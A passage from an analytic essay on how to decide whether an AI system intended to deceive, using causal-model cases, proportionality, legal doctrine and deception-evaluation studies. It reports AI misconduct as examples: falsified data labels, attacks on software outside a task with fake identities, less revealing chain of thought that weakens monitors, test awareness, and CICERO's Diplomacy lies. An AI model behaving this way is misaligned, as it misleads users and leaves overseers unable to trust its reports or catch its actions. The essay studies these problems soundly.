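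| Study | Who agreed with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Three AI judges | Unanimous in 346 of 392 runs |
| Casey and colleagues | Three people and the final classification, on 24 runs | 85% on the exact category |
| *Lies We Can See* | Two people | Kappa 0.792 |
| *Lies We Can See* | A person and an AI judge | Kappa 0.709 |
| Asad and colleagues | People and the AI monitor | F1 score 0.916 |
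| *DECOR* | Two experts | Kappa above 0.80 in most domains, but 0.554 for responses about education |

(An F1 score is high only if the monitor catches most of the cases that people call deceptive and rarely flags others.)

These figures show that the labels are fairly repeatable, but not that the case has only one apt model. If a rubric lists concealed risks as a form of deception, graders who follow it will agree about silence because they are applying the same rule. Two teams with different rubrics could each have a kappa of 0.9 and still disagree with each other about every omission.

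Low agreement is also ambiguous. The experts may have disagreed about education because the transcripts omitted relevant facts, because one of them was careless, or because they drew different lines between misleading a student and leaving the student uninformed. The evaluators could find out by asking the experts what they think would have happened in other circumstances. If the experts give the same answers but still choose different labels, more evidence of that kind won't resolve their disagreement.

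Casey and colleagues combine their AI judges' verdicts on a whole run, rather than combining their judgments on each condition separately. The judges label individual messages without knowing each agent's role or the outcome of the game. A fixed procedure then turns each judge's labels into a verdict, and the majority verdict is final. Taking a majority on each label first could have produced a verdict that no single judge's labels supported.

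### Tests of intent that go beyond a grader's impression

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* gives an explicit test of intent. A language model answers pairs of questions of the same size about chains of links, one with a complete chain and one with a broken chain. If the model does consistently better on one kind, the study infers a hidden objective. It counts a tendency to complete broken chains as an intention to fabricate, and a tendency to break complete ones as an intention to conceal.

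The score is easy to reproduce, and comparing questions of similar difficulty helps rule out a general lack of ability. But a system that completes chains out of habit would get the same score, even if nothing in it responds to what the user will believe. The study's second measure uses a follow-up question to check whether the model's answers are consistent. This gives evidence about what the model believes rather than what it aims for.

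Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, looking for cases in which the AI strategically misrepresented, omitted or concealed important information. Apollo also changed what Astra knew about the consequences of its actions. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in the prompt that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing.

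This fits the idea that Astra had falsified labels to protect other models and stopped once it learned that doing so would hurt them. But the explanation may also have reminded Astra that accuracy mattered, much as naming C-4 may have changed GPT-4's priorities. Apollo could distinguish these two possibilities by stressing accuracy without mentioning welfare. Apollo also cautions that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour is not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, including in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort.

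OpenAI relies heavily on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, so a grader can apply it without identifying the AI's aim. Level 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, while neither received any at level 4.

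A separate monitor looks for cases in which Astra behaved well because it had reasoned about being graded or watched. OpenAI notes in the system card that the monitor's judgement is "necessarily not causal", since the monitor interprets what Astra wrote and doesn't test how Astra would have behaved without that reasoning.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that if a model can deceive without writing about it, labels based only on written reasoning will mark all such deception as benign. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A drop in flags could therefore reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both.

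### Which uses need a verdict on intent?

Much of the harm in Case A does not depend on whether the AI intended to deceive, although the decision example assigned a loss of 100 to missing that intention. The faulty service keeps running whether the AI wanted to convince the supervisor or only to keep her from becoming suspicious. She needs an accurate report to protect her customers, and a company that finds misleading reports can check them automatically without settling why the AI produced them.

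*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point about flattery. An AI that validates whatever users believe may reinforce a vulnerable person's delusions. Developers can measure this behaviour and train against it, whether or not the AI intends to mislead anyone. Intent becomes more important if the AI can detect tests, because it might hide the behaviour during them.

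The problem here is predicting what an AI will do elsewhere. OpenAI's reasons for measuring deception are that it interferes with supervision and that it may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. The same misleading act can support very different predictions, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates with animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs based on how an opponent is likely to react, and would play differently against someone else. We can test for the difference by making the dog's owner visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it was probably following a habit.

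The modellers in Case A make the same predictions, so residual underdetermination causes less trouble than one might expect. A developer who wants to know how an AI will behave should therefore ask the modellers for their predictions instead of their verdicts on deception.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the task, and it created fake identities to deceive their developers. It also often considered whether the environment was simulated. The Institute needs to know whether Astra would do the same if it thought the projects were real, and it is running follow-up experiments. It can answer that question without deciding exactly what Astra wanted a simulated developer to believe.

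Researchers who build deception detectors need labels, and they could use only the transcripts on which every apt model agrees. The labels would be cleaner, but this would remove many cases of omission, where we should most expect the models to disagree. The detector might then do well in testing and fail on reports that don't mention that a file is missing.

Blame depends most directly on the verdict. Suppose a contract lets a customer cancel if the supplier's AI intentionally causes a false belief. In Case A, the customer and the supplier could agree on every fact and prediction and still disagree about whether the customer can cancel. If the contract instead covered false reports made to keep someone from learning of a fault, the customer could cancel under either model.

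## Which further principles could choose between apt models, and at what cost?

Suppose the customer and the supplier in the contract dispute agree on every fact, and each has an apt model that supports its side. They need a further principle to decide whether the customer can cancel. Some candidate principles concern the model itself, such as one about how much detail its variables should contain. Others concern what people want the verdict for.

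### How much detail does a cause need?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo thinks "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at any red target (*Proportionality*, 2021). "Because it was coloured" would be too general, since she would have ignored a blue target. Philosophers call a cause proportional if it is neither too specific nor too general for its effect.

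Yablo's definition, which Rubenstein (2023) sets out in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, has two parts:

- A cause is **enough** if the effect did not depend on the specific form that the cause took. The target's being red is enough, because Sophie would have pecked if it had been red without being scarlet.
- A cause is **required** if nothing more general would have done instead. The target's being scarlet is not required, because its being red would have done.

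In Case A, the AI's false report convinces the supervisor that the service is sound, but the service would also have kept running if she had stayed undecided. It keeps running if and only if she does not believe it is faulty. This favours the range with two values, in which the AI intended only that she lack a true belief. It also avoids the implausible result that the AI intended her to be nearly sure.

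There is good reason to apply proportionality to intention, because the intention test is already limited to the smallest group of outcomes and the shortest list of settings. That is how we excluded the newsletter from Alice's reasons for giving to charity. Proportionality applies the same restriction to the content of each outcome. The supervisor's conviction was useful to the AI only because it kept her from believing there was a fault.

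But agents often choose a specific means when something more general would have served. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, although drinking any poison would have killed him. Someone who picks hemlock from a shelf of poisons surely intends the victim to drink hemlock, yet strict proportionality implies that the poisoner intends only that the victim drink poison. Similarly, if the AI chose to convince the supervisor, the fact that leaving her undecided would also have worked hardly excuses it.

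A defender of the three-value model might add that neither report could have left her undecided, so convincing her was a necessary means, and Ward and colleagues count necessary means as intended. But if the false report could only have made her nearly sure, then making her nearly sure was also necessary, and the argument brings back the result that proportionality was supposed to avoid.

Proportionality can also favour causes that are too general. Sophie the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain electrically. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation" is therefore more proportional than "a red target", but it would be strange to call it the cause. Yablo would balance proportionality against naturalness, which counts against such mixtures. Someone could object that "does not believe the service faulty" is also a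 mixture, since it covers both believing that the service works and being undecided.

McDonald describes a strict version of the principle, in which the values of a cause and its effect must match one to one, and a weaker version, which requires only that each value of the cause could be changed to another value that makes a difference to the effect. The three-value range fails the strict test because two of its values keep the service running. It passes the weaker test because changing either of those values to "believes faulty" stops the service. But the range that separates "fairly sure" from "nearly sure" also passes the weaker test, so that test can't choose between the two ranges.

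It also matters whether proportionality determines which causal claims are true or only which are most useful. Woodward (2021), in *Chapter 8: Proportionality*, treats it as a matter of degree and denies that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. On that view, the two-value model may explain the AI's behaviour better without making the other modeller wrong. Caroline Touborg suggests that anyone who makes proportionality necessary for causation should define it relative to a domain of events. Two modellers could then choose different domains and so still disagree.

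In Case B, an AI falsely claims to have done some safety checks, and we can explain the reviewer's signature either by her belief that the checks were done or by her having no open doubts. If having no open doubts is a more specific version of believing the checks were done, then by Yablo's definition the belief is not enough, since she would not have signed if she had held it but had another doubt. This seems to favour the doubts model, but by the same reasoning a red target is not enough to make Sophie peck, because she would not have pecked if she had been wearing a blindfold. *Part II* reports Jens Jäger's response that proportionality should not be used to separate causes from background conditions. The absence of other doubts is a background condition, so on this view the principle doesn't decide Case B.

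Proportionality also does not decide Case C, where an AI's message and a site's manual both tell a technician the same falsehood. The technician would have believed the falsehood without the message, and Yablo acknowledged that redundant causes are a problem for proportionality. Besides, the modellers use the same variables and disagree only about what is normal.

### Separating different processes

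Michael Strevens offers a more promising rule for Case A. He thinks the different ways a cause can occur should lead to the effect by similar processes. *Part II* explains that if a pigeon's brain processed dark shades very differently from other shades, "dark red" might not be too specific a cause, even though the pigeon would also have pecked at lighter reds.

A supervisor who is convinced that the service is sound has decided to leave it running, whereas under an undecided supervisor it keeps running only because nobody has stopped it. If these are different processes, the two states of mind should have separate values. Supervisors who are fairly sure and nearly sure presumably make the same decision in the same way, so those states should share a value. This rule would give us three values instead of two or four, and the AI would have intended a false belief.

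However, we would need to know when two processes are similar enough to group together. A physicist might find differences between any two supervisors, while a psychologist might describe conviction and indecision as points on one scale of confidence. The rule also makes the AI's intention depend on the supervisor's psychology, which the AI may know nothing about. We could apply the rule to the AI's model of her, but then we would need to find out what that model contains.

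Woodward also recommends separate variables for factors that we can change independently and that work through different pathways. In Case B, we could remove the reviewer's doubts about the checks while leaving her other doubts alone, or the reverse. That supports using separate variables for the two kinds of doubt, and in a model that does so, the AI intended her to believe that the checks were done. The pathway condition is harder to apply, because any open doubt seems to stop her from signing in the same way.

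### Why rules about mediating variables don't help with belief

Gallow and McDonald propose rules about which variables a model may leave out. Both allow a modeller to omit a variable that, in McDonald's terms, fully mediates between a cause and its effect. For example, pulling a gun's trigger drops the hammer, which fires the gun. A variable for the hammer fully mediates between the trigger and the shot because, once we fix what the hammer does, the trigger makes no further difference. A finite model couldn't include every such variable, since countless events happen between any cause and its effect.

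A variable partially mediates between a cause and an effect if the cause influences the effect both through that variable and independently of it. Suppose we model the king's coffee with a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Poisoning the coffee affects that variable and also directly affects whether the king survives. McDonald argues that an apt model must include every variable of this kind, a requirement she calls Evident Mediation. Some dependencies show up only when we hold another event fixed, and we can't hold it fixed if the model leaves it out.

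In Case A, the supervisor's belief fully mediates between the report and the service. Once we fix what she believes, changing the report doesn't change the service. McDonald's rule therefore doesn't require the model to include her belief, let alone give it a particular range. If the report also affected the service by a second route, for instance because the release system read it, her belief would partially mediate and McDonald's rule would require the model to include it. But a variable with either two or three values would meet that requirement.

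Case B is similar. Each model has one variable between the AI's claim and the reviewer's signature, and that variable fully mediates the claim's effect. The reviewer's other doubts aren't mediators, because they don't depend on what the AI claims. McDonald explicitly excludes such background conditions from her requirement.

Her rule does bear on Case C, because she proposes it as a replacement for normality orderings. The case is symmetrical, like two rocks hitting a window at the same moment, so there is no partially mediating variable to add. Without a normality ordering, both the message and the manual are causes of the technician's belief. This settles the case only if an accurate manual was possible, which McDonald thinks depends on the modal profile. Gallow keeps the distinction between defaults and deviations, so the modellers could still disagree about which states are defaults.

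### Simplicity and the system's own concepts

Perhaps we should choose the simplest model that is accurate. In Case A, this favours two values over three. But an even simpler model omits the supervisor's belief and connects the report directly to the service, and in that model the AI had no intention about anybody's beliefs. To avoid this, we would need a reason other than simplicity to decide beforehand that her belief belongs in the model.

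In Case B, the two models are equally simple, since each has one two-valued variable between the claim and the signature. In Case C, the simplest choice is to omit the normality ordering, and the message then counts as a cause. Simplicity also depends on the variables we start with, as in Hall's example of the voting reports.

Another proposal is to use only the distinctions that the AI makes. This can exclude ranges finer than the AI can represent, but not ranges finer than its aim. We could combine it with proportionality by choosing the most general concept the AI has that would have served its purpose. If the AI has a concept of a convinced supervisor but none of a supervisor who merely isn't suspicious, then by this rule it intended to convince her.

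Oddly, that combination would treat a more capable AI differently from a cruder one that sent the same report. The more capable AI would probably have both concepts, so it would count as intending only to avoid suspicion, while the cruder AI would count as intending a false belief. We could avoid this by asking the better question of which concept actually guided the choice, but there may be no unique answer if several incompatible algorithms fit the same network.

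| Principle | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportionality | Two values, so no intended false belief | No decision, if other doubts are background | No decision |
| Weaker proportionality | Allows both models | Allows both models | No decision |
| Separating different processes | Three values, if conviction and indecision work differently | Some support for the checks model | No decision |
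| Evident Mediation | No decision | No decision | The message is a cause, if an accurate manual was possible |
| Simplicity | Two values, or no belief variable | A tie | The message is a cause |
| The system's own concepts | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | No decision |

### Choosing the model by what the verdict is for

None of these principles settles all three cases, and people who need a decision may have other reasons to prefer one model. The next table shows what several approaches based on such reasons would imply.

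| Approach | Cases A and B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by purpose | Depends on the question that needs an answer | Depends on the question that needs an answer |
| Precaution | The AI intended a false belief | The message was a cause |
| Advance commitment | Whatever the agreed model implies | Whatever the agreed model implies |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Intended, unless the developer can show otherwise | A cause, unless the developer can show otherwise |
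| Judge the design | Examine the developer's choices instead | May still need a verdict on causation |
| Presume that foreseeable results are intended | The AI intended a false belief | Still needs a verdict on causation |
| Define deception without intent | Deceptive, if part of a regular pattern | Depends on how often the message makes a difference |

Courts already define intent differently for different purposes. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Contract law protects people who rely on such signs, whereas criminal law uses intent to allocate blame. Gervais and Nay conclude that an AI system's conduct could count as intentional in tort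 law, which deals with compensation for harm, but not in criminal law, and they regard this variation as an advantage.

A company could do the same in Case A. It could use two values to find out whether the AI kept the truth from the supervisor, and three to decide whether to compensate someone who relied on her certificate, because she would have signed only if she was convinced. In Case C, a court assigning blame could rank worlds by what manuals should say. An engineer deciding what to repair could rank them by what the site's manuals usually say, since correcting the AI alone would leave most technicians misinformed.

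Some philosophers welcome this kind of relativity in causation generally. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) starts from the aim of Woodward's theory, to provide causal concepts that help us reason about deliberately changing things. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables and later removed that relativity from his broadest definition.

An obvious objection is that we no longer learn anything about the AI from such a verdict. The same act could count as intended deception on Monday, when the company is considering compensation, but not on Tuesday, when it is considering repairs, so the verdict seems to be about the company.

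Philosophers of science have discussed a similar worry. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need more evidence that a drug is free of a deadly ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The first finding is still about the drug, even though ethics helped set the standard of evidence.

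Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about how probable something is. Neither argument addresses the difficulty in Case A, because their debate concerns the risk of getting a fact wrong, and the modellers have all the facts.

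Heather Douglas's work comes closer. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discusses rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours and had to put borderline slides in one category or another. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that values may properly help scientists choose what to study, but they must not accept an answer because they would like it to be true.

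This suggests the best reply to the objection. The company's purposes can determine whether it asks "Did the AI aim to convince her?" or "Did the AI aim to keep her from suspecting a fault?" Once the company has chosen a question and a model for answering it, the AI's payoffs determine the answer, whatever the company prefers. The verdict is therefore about the AI, though it answers only the question the company asked. The reply is weaker if readers hear only that "the AI intended to deceive", or if the company knew the answers before it chose the question.

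### Fixing the model in advance

A developer who has seen the results could choose whichever apt model implies that its product did not intend to deceive. In Case A, that would be the model with two values. The developer could even cite strict proportionality as a respectable reason for the choice.

To prevent this, evaluators could write down their model before the test, as medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before collecting data. They would need to record the range of each variable, the reference policies and, if they use one, the normality ordering. They could still add variables afterwards by conservative extension without affecting the intention test, but evaluators interested in causation would also need a rule about which additions count.

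Committing to a model in advance doesn't help if the developer chooses the model alone. A company that knows its AI tends to leave people uninformed could commit to a two-valued variable, with no separate value for indecision, years before anyone complains. The customer or a regulator should therefore have a say. In a contract, the parties could agree to treat indecision as a separate state, and the supplier could set its price accordingly.

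Evaluators also cannot foresee every belief that an AI might try to influence. If they list only beliefs about test results and the AI misleads someone about who approved a change, their model will leave that belief out. They could commit in advance to a procedure for adding beliefs, such as giving every new belief the same three values. That would still leave room for argument about which belief to add, as in Case B, but much less than if they chose the whole model after seeing the results.

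### Precaution and the burden of proof

Another response is to apply the "at least one" rule as a precaution. Starace and colleagues use a similar rule when they classify research on deceptive algorithms. They score each project on five dimensions, including the severity of possible harm and the number of people it could affect. The worst score determines the safeguards, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset one serious danger. They classify projects by what the research could enable, regardless of what the researcher intends.

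Precaution has a greater drawback when used to judge acts, because it can label honest systems deceptive. Suppose a medical AI sees a harmless shadow on a scan and truthfully tells the patient, "Nothing here needs treatment." She wrongly concludes that the scan was completely clear. If the AI had mentioned the shadow, she would have insisted on a risky biopsy. She would have declined the biopsy whether she believed the scan was clear or had no opinion about it.

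If the AI's payoff is 1 when the patient avoids the biopsy, a three-value model implies that the AI intended her to believe something false. A two-value model implies only that it intended her not to know about the shadow. A precautionary principle would classify the AI's answer as deceptive, though many people would call it tactful. A developer who wanted to avoid that label might train the AI to mention every shadow, and some patients would then have unnecessary biopsies.

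A defender of precaution can reply that it should guide how we respond to an act rather than how we classify it. The hospital could have a doctor review such answers without declaring that the AI deceives its patients. The defender can also follow Rudner in counting the harm of false alarms as well as that of missed deception. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI's behaviour as intentional more readily in medicine, finance and education, and where users are children or otherwise vulnerable. This is easier to justify than a low threshold everywhere, although the scan example shows that false alarms can do harm even in medicine.

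We could also put the burden of proof on the developer. Gervais and Nay suggest that if a company controls a system but can't explain what the system did, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the worse explanation. They also describe a European proposal to presume causation in some cases involving AI unless the defendant could rebut the presumption. The European Commission later withdrew the proposal.

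Putting the burden of proof on the developer works well when facts are missing, because it gives the party with the logs a reason to produce them. When Claude submitted a false tip to the police, Anthropic was much better placed than anyone else to find out why. The burden works less well when the models still disagree after the developer has disclosed everything, as in Case A. No further evidence could discharge it, so the developer would always lose, just as it would under precaution.

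Still, a developer who knew this could design its products to avoid disputed cases. It could train the monitoring AI to state its uncertainty, or require a coding agent to list every missing file. The burden could therefore be a useful incentive for future designs, even if it would be an unfair test of past intentions.

### Judging the design or the conduct

We could ask why the developer built the AI as it did, instead of asking what the AI intended. Gervais and Nay find this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who took his own life after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. The plaintiff claimed that the company had designed and released a product whose foreseeable behaviour put vulnerable users at unreasonable risk, not that the chatbot intended harm. Early in the case, the court rejected the company's attempt to treat it as one about protected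 speech.

In Case A, we would ask why the developer gave the AI a payoff for keeping the service running that didn't depend on whether its reports were true. The answer may be in emails, training records and test results. But people's intentions can be underdetermined too. The developer might have wanted supervisors to be convinced, or only to leave the service alone. Many legal claims about design don't require us to know which, because it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care.

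Gervais and Nay also list features that make it more reasonable to treat an AI's conduct as intentional, such as acting on its own initiative and pursuing an objective despite obstacles. In their experiments, AI agents kept to their objectives in all 50 trials in which one failure led to another. Such persistence is useful evidence that a system has an objective, but it may not show which one. An AI that persistently tries to keep a service running fits both models of Case A.

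In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways for the law to avoid relying on an AI's actual intentions. It could presume that an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could hold the people who design and use the AI to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for the law ever to require proof of someone's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom. If people were liable for every damaging error about a public figure, they might stop saying true and valuable things for fear of being sued. An AI has no comparable freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence it. Ayres and Balkin also believe that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief.

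One of their examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what a person has done. They would treat the model as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and added filters for harmful claims, rather than whether the model lied. They would keep the ordinary rules of defamation, with some qualifications, for a person who publishes what the model wrote. For example, if someone designed the prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, they think the law should treat this as actual malice, which normally means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

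The presumption of intent settles Cases A and B, since the AI could foresee that its reports would produce false beliefs. But it removes the distinction between intended and foreseeable effects, which the intention test was designed to draw. Bob could foresee that the fire in his garage would destroy Alice's car, so the presumption counts destroying the car as intended, just like getting the insurance money. That may be acceptable for deciding who should pay for the car, but it is less helpful for predicting what Bob will do next time, when no car is nearby.

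A standard of reasonable care doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't attribute an aim to the AI. But neither method settles Case C. Someone who sues over a careless design normally has to show that the design caused the harm. When each of two acts would have been enough on its own to cause a physical injury, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, treats both as causes. By analogy, the AI's message would be a cause of the technician's belief. That is a choice about how to assign responsibility, and a scientist studying the same event wouldn't have to follow it.

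### Defining deception without intent

We could also drop intent from the definition of deception, as Park, Goldstein and colleagues do. They count a system as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. One of their examples is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion, and told Germany that England was ready to be attacked.

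On this definition, we can settle Case A by looking at many reports. If the monitoring AI regularly convinces supervisors that faulty services are sound, and does so because this keeps the services running, it is deceptive. We don't need to decide whether it aimed to convince them or only to keep them from becoming suspicious. The same is true of Case B if the AI regularly makes false claims about its checks. But an AI whose silence leaves people undecided doesn't cause a false belief, so it wouldn't be deceptive even if it stayed silent for the same reason.

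Looking at a pattern also turns the causal dispute in Case C into a question we can answer by counting. One manual in 50 at the site is right about backups. If 1,000 technicians each read a different manual and a false message from the AI, the manuals alone would have misled about 980 of them. The AI's messages would mislead the other 20 or so, who would otherwise have been right. Both modellers can accept these figures, although they may still disagree about a single technician who read two false statements.

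The drawback is that we may lose the difference between error and deceit. Park and colleagues include "imitative deception", in which a language model repeats common misconceptions from its training data, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A person who repeated this myth would usually be mistaken, not deceitful. The two problems also need different remedies. Better information may correct an error, but a system that benefits from people's false beliefs may use it to mislead them more effectively.

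Park and colleagues can reply that their definition doesn't cover every error, because the false beliefs must serve some outcome other than the truth. Developers can test for this by giving the AI better information to see whether the false statements stop, then changing what it gains from them to see whether they return. Two apt models of the kind in Case A predict the same results, so developers can distinguish error from deceit here without choosing between the models.

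But that reply depends largely on the words "as a means", which bring back part of the idea of intention. A developer willing to keep that part can ask whether the AI made a false statement in order to keep someone from believing the truth. The answer is yes in both models of Case A and no for an honest mistake. The test has to require a false statement because an AI that refuses to reveal a password also aims to keep someone from learning the truth. But this requirement also excludes the report that never mentions a missing file. To include that report but not the refusal, the developer would have to specify what the AI had a duty to disclose.
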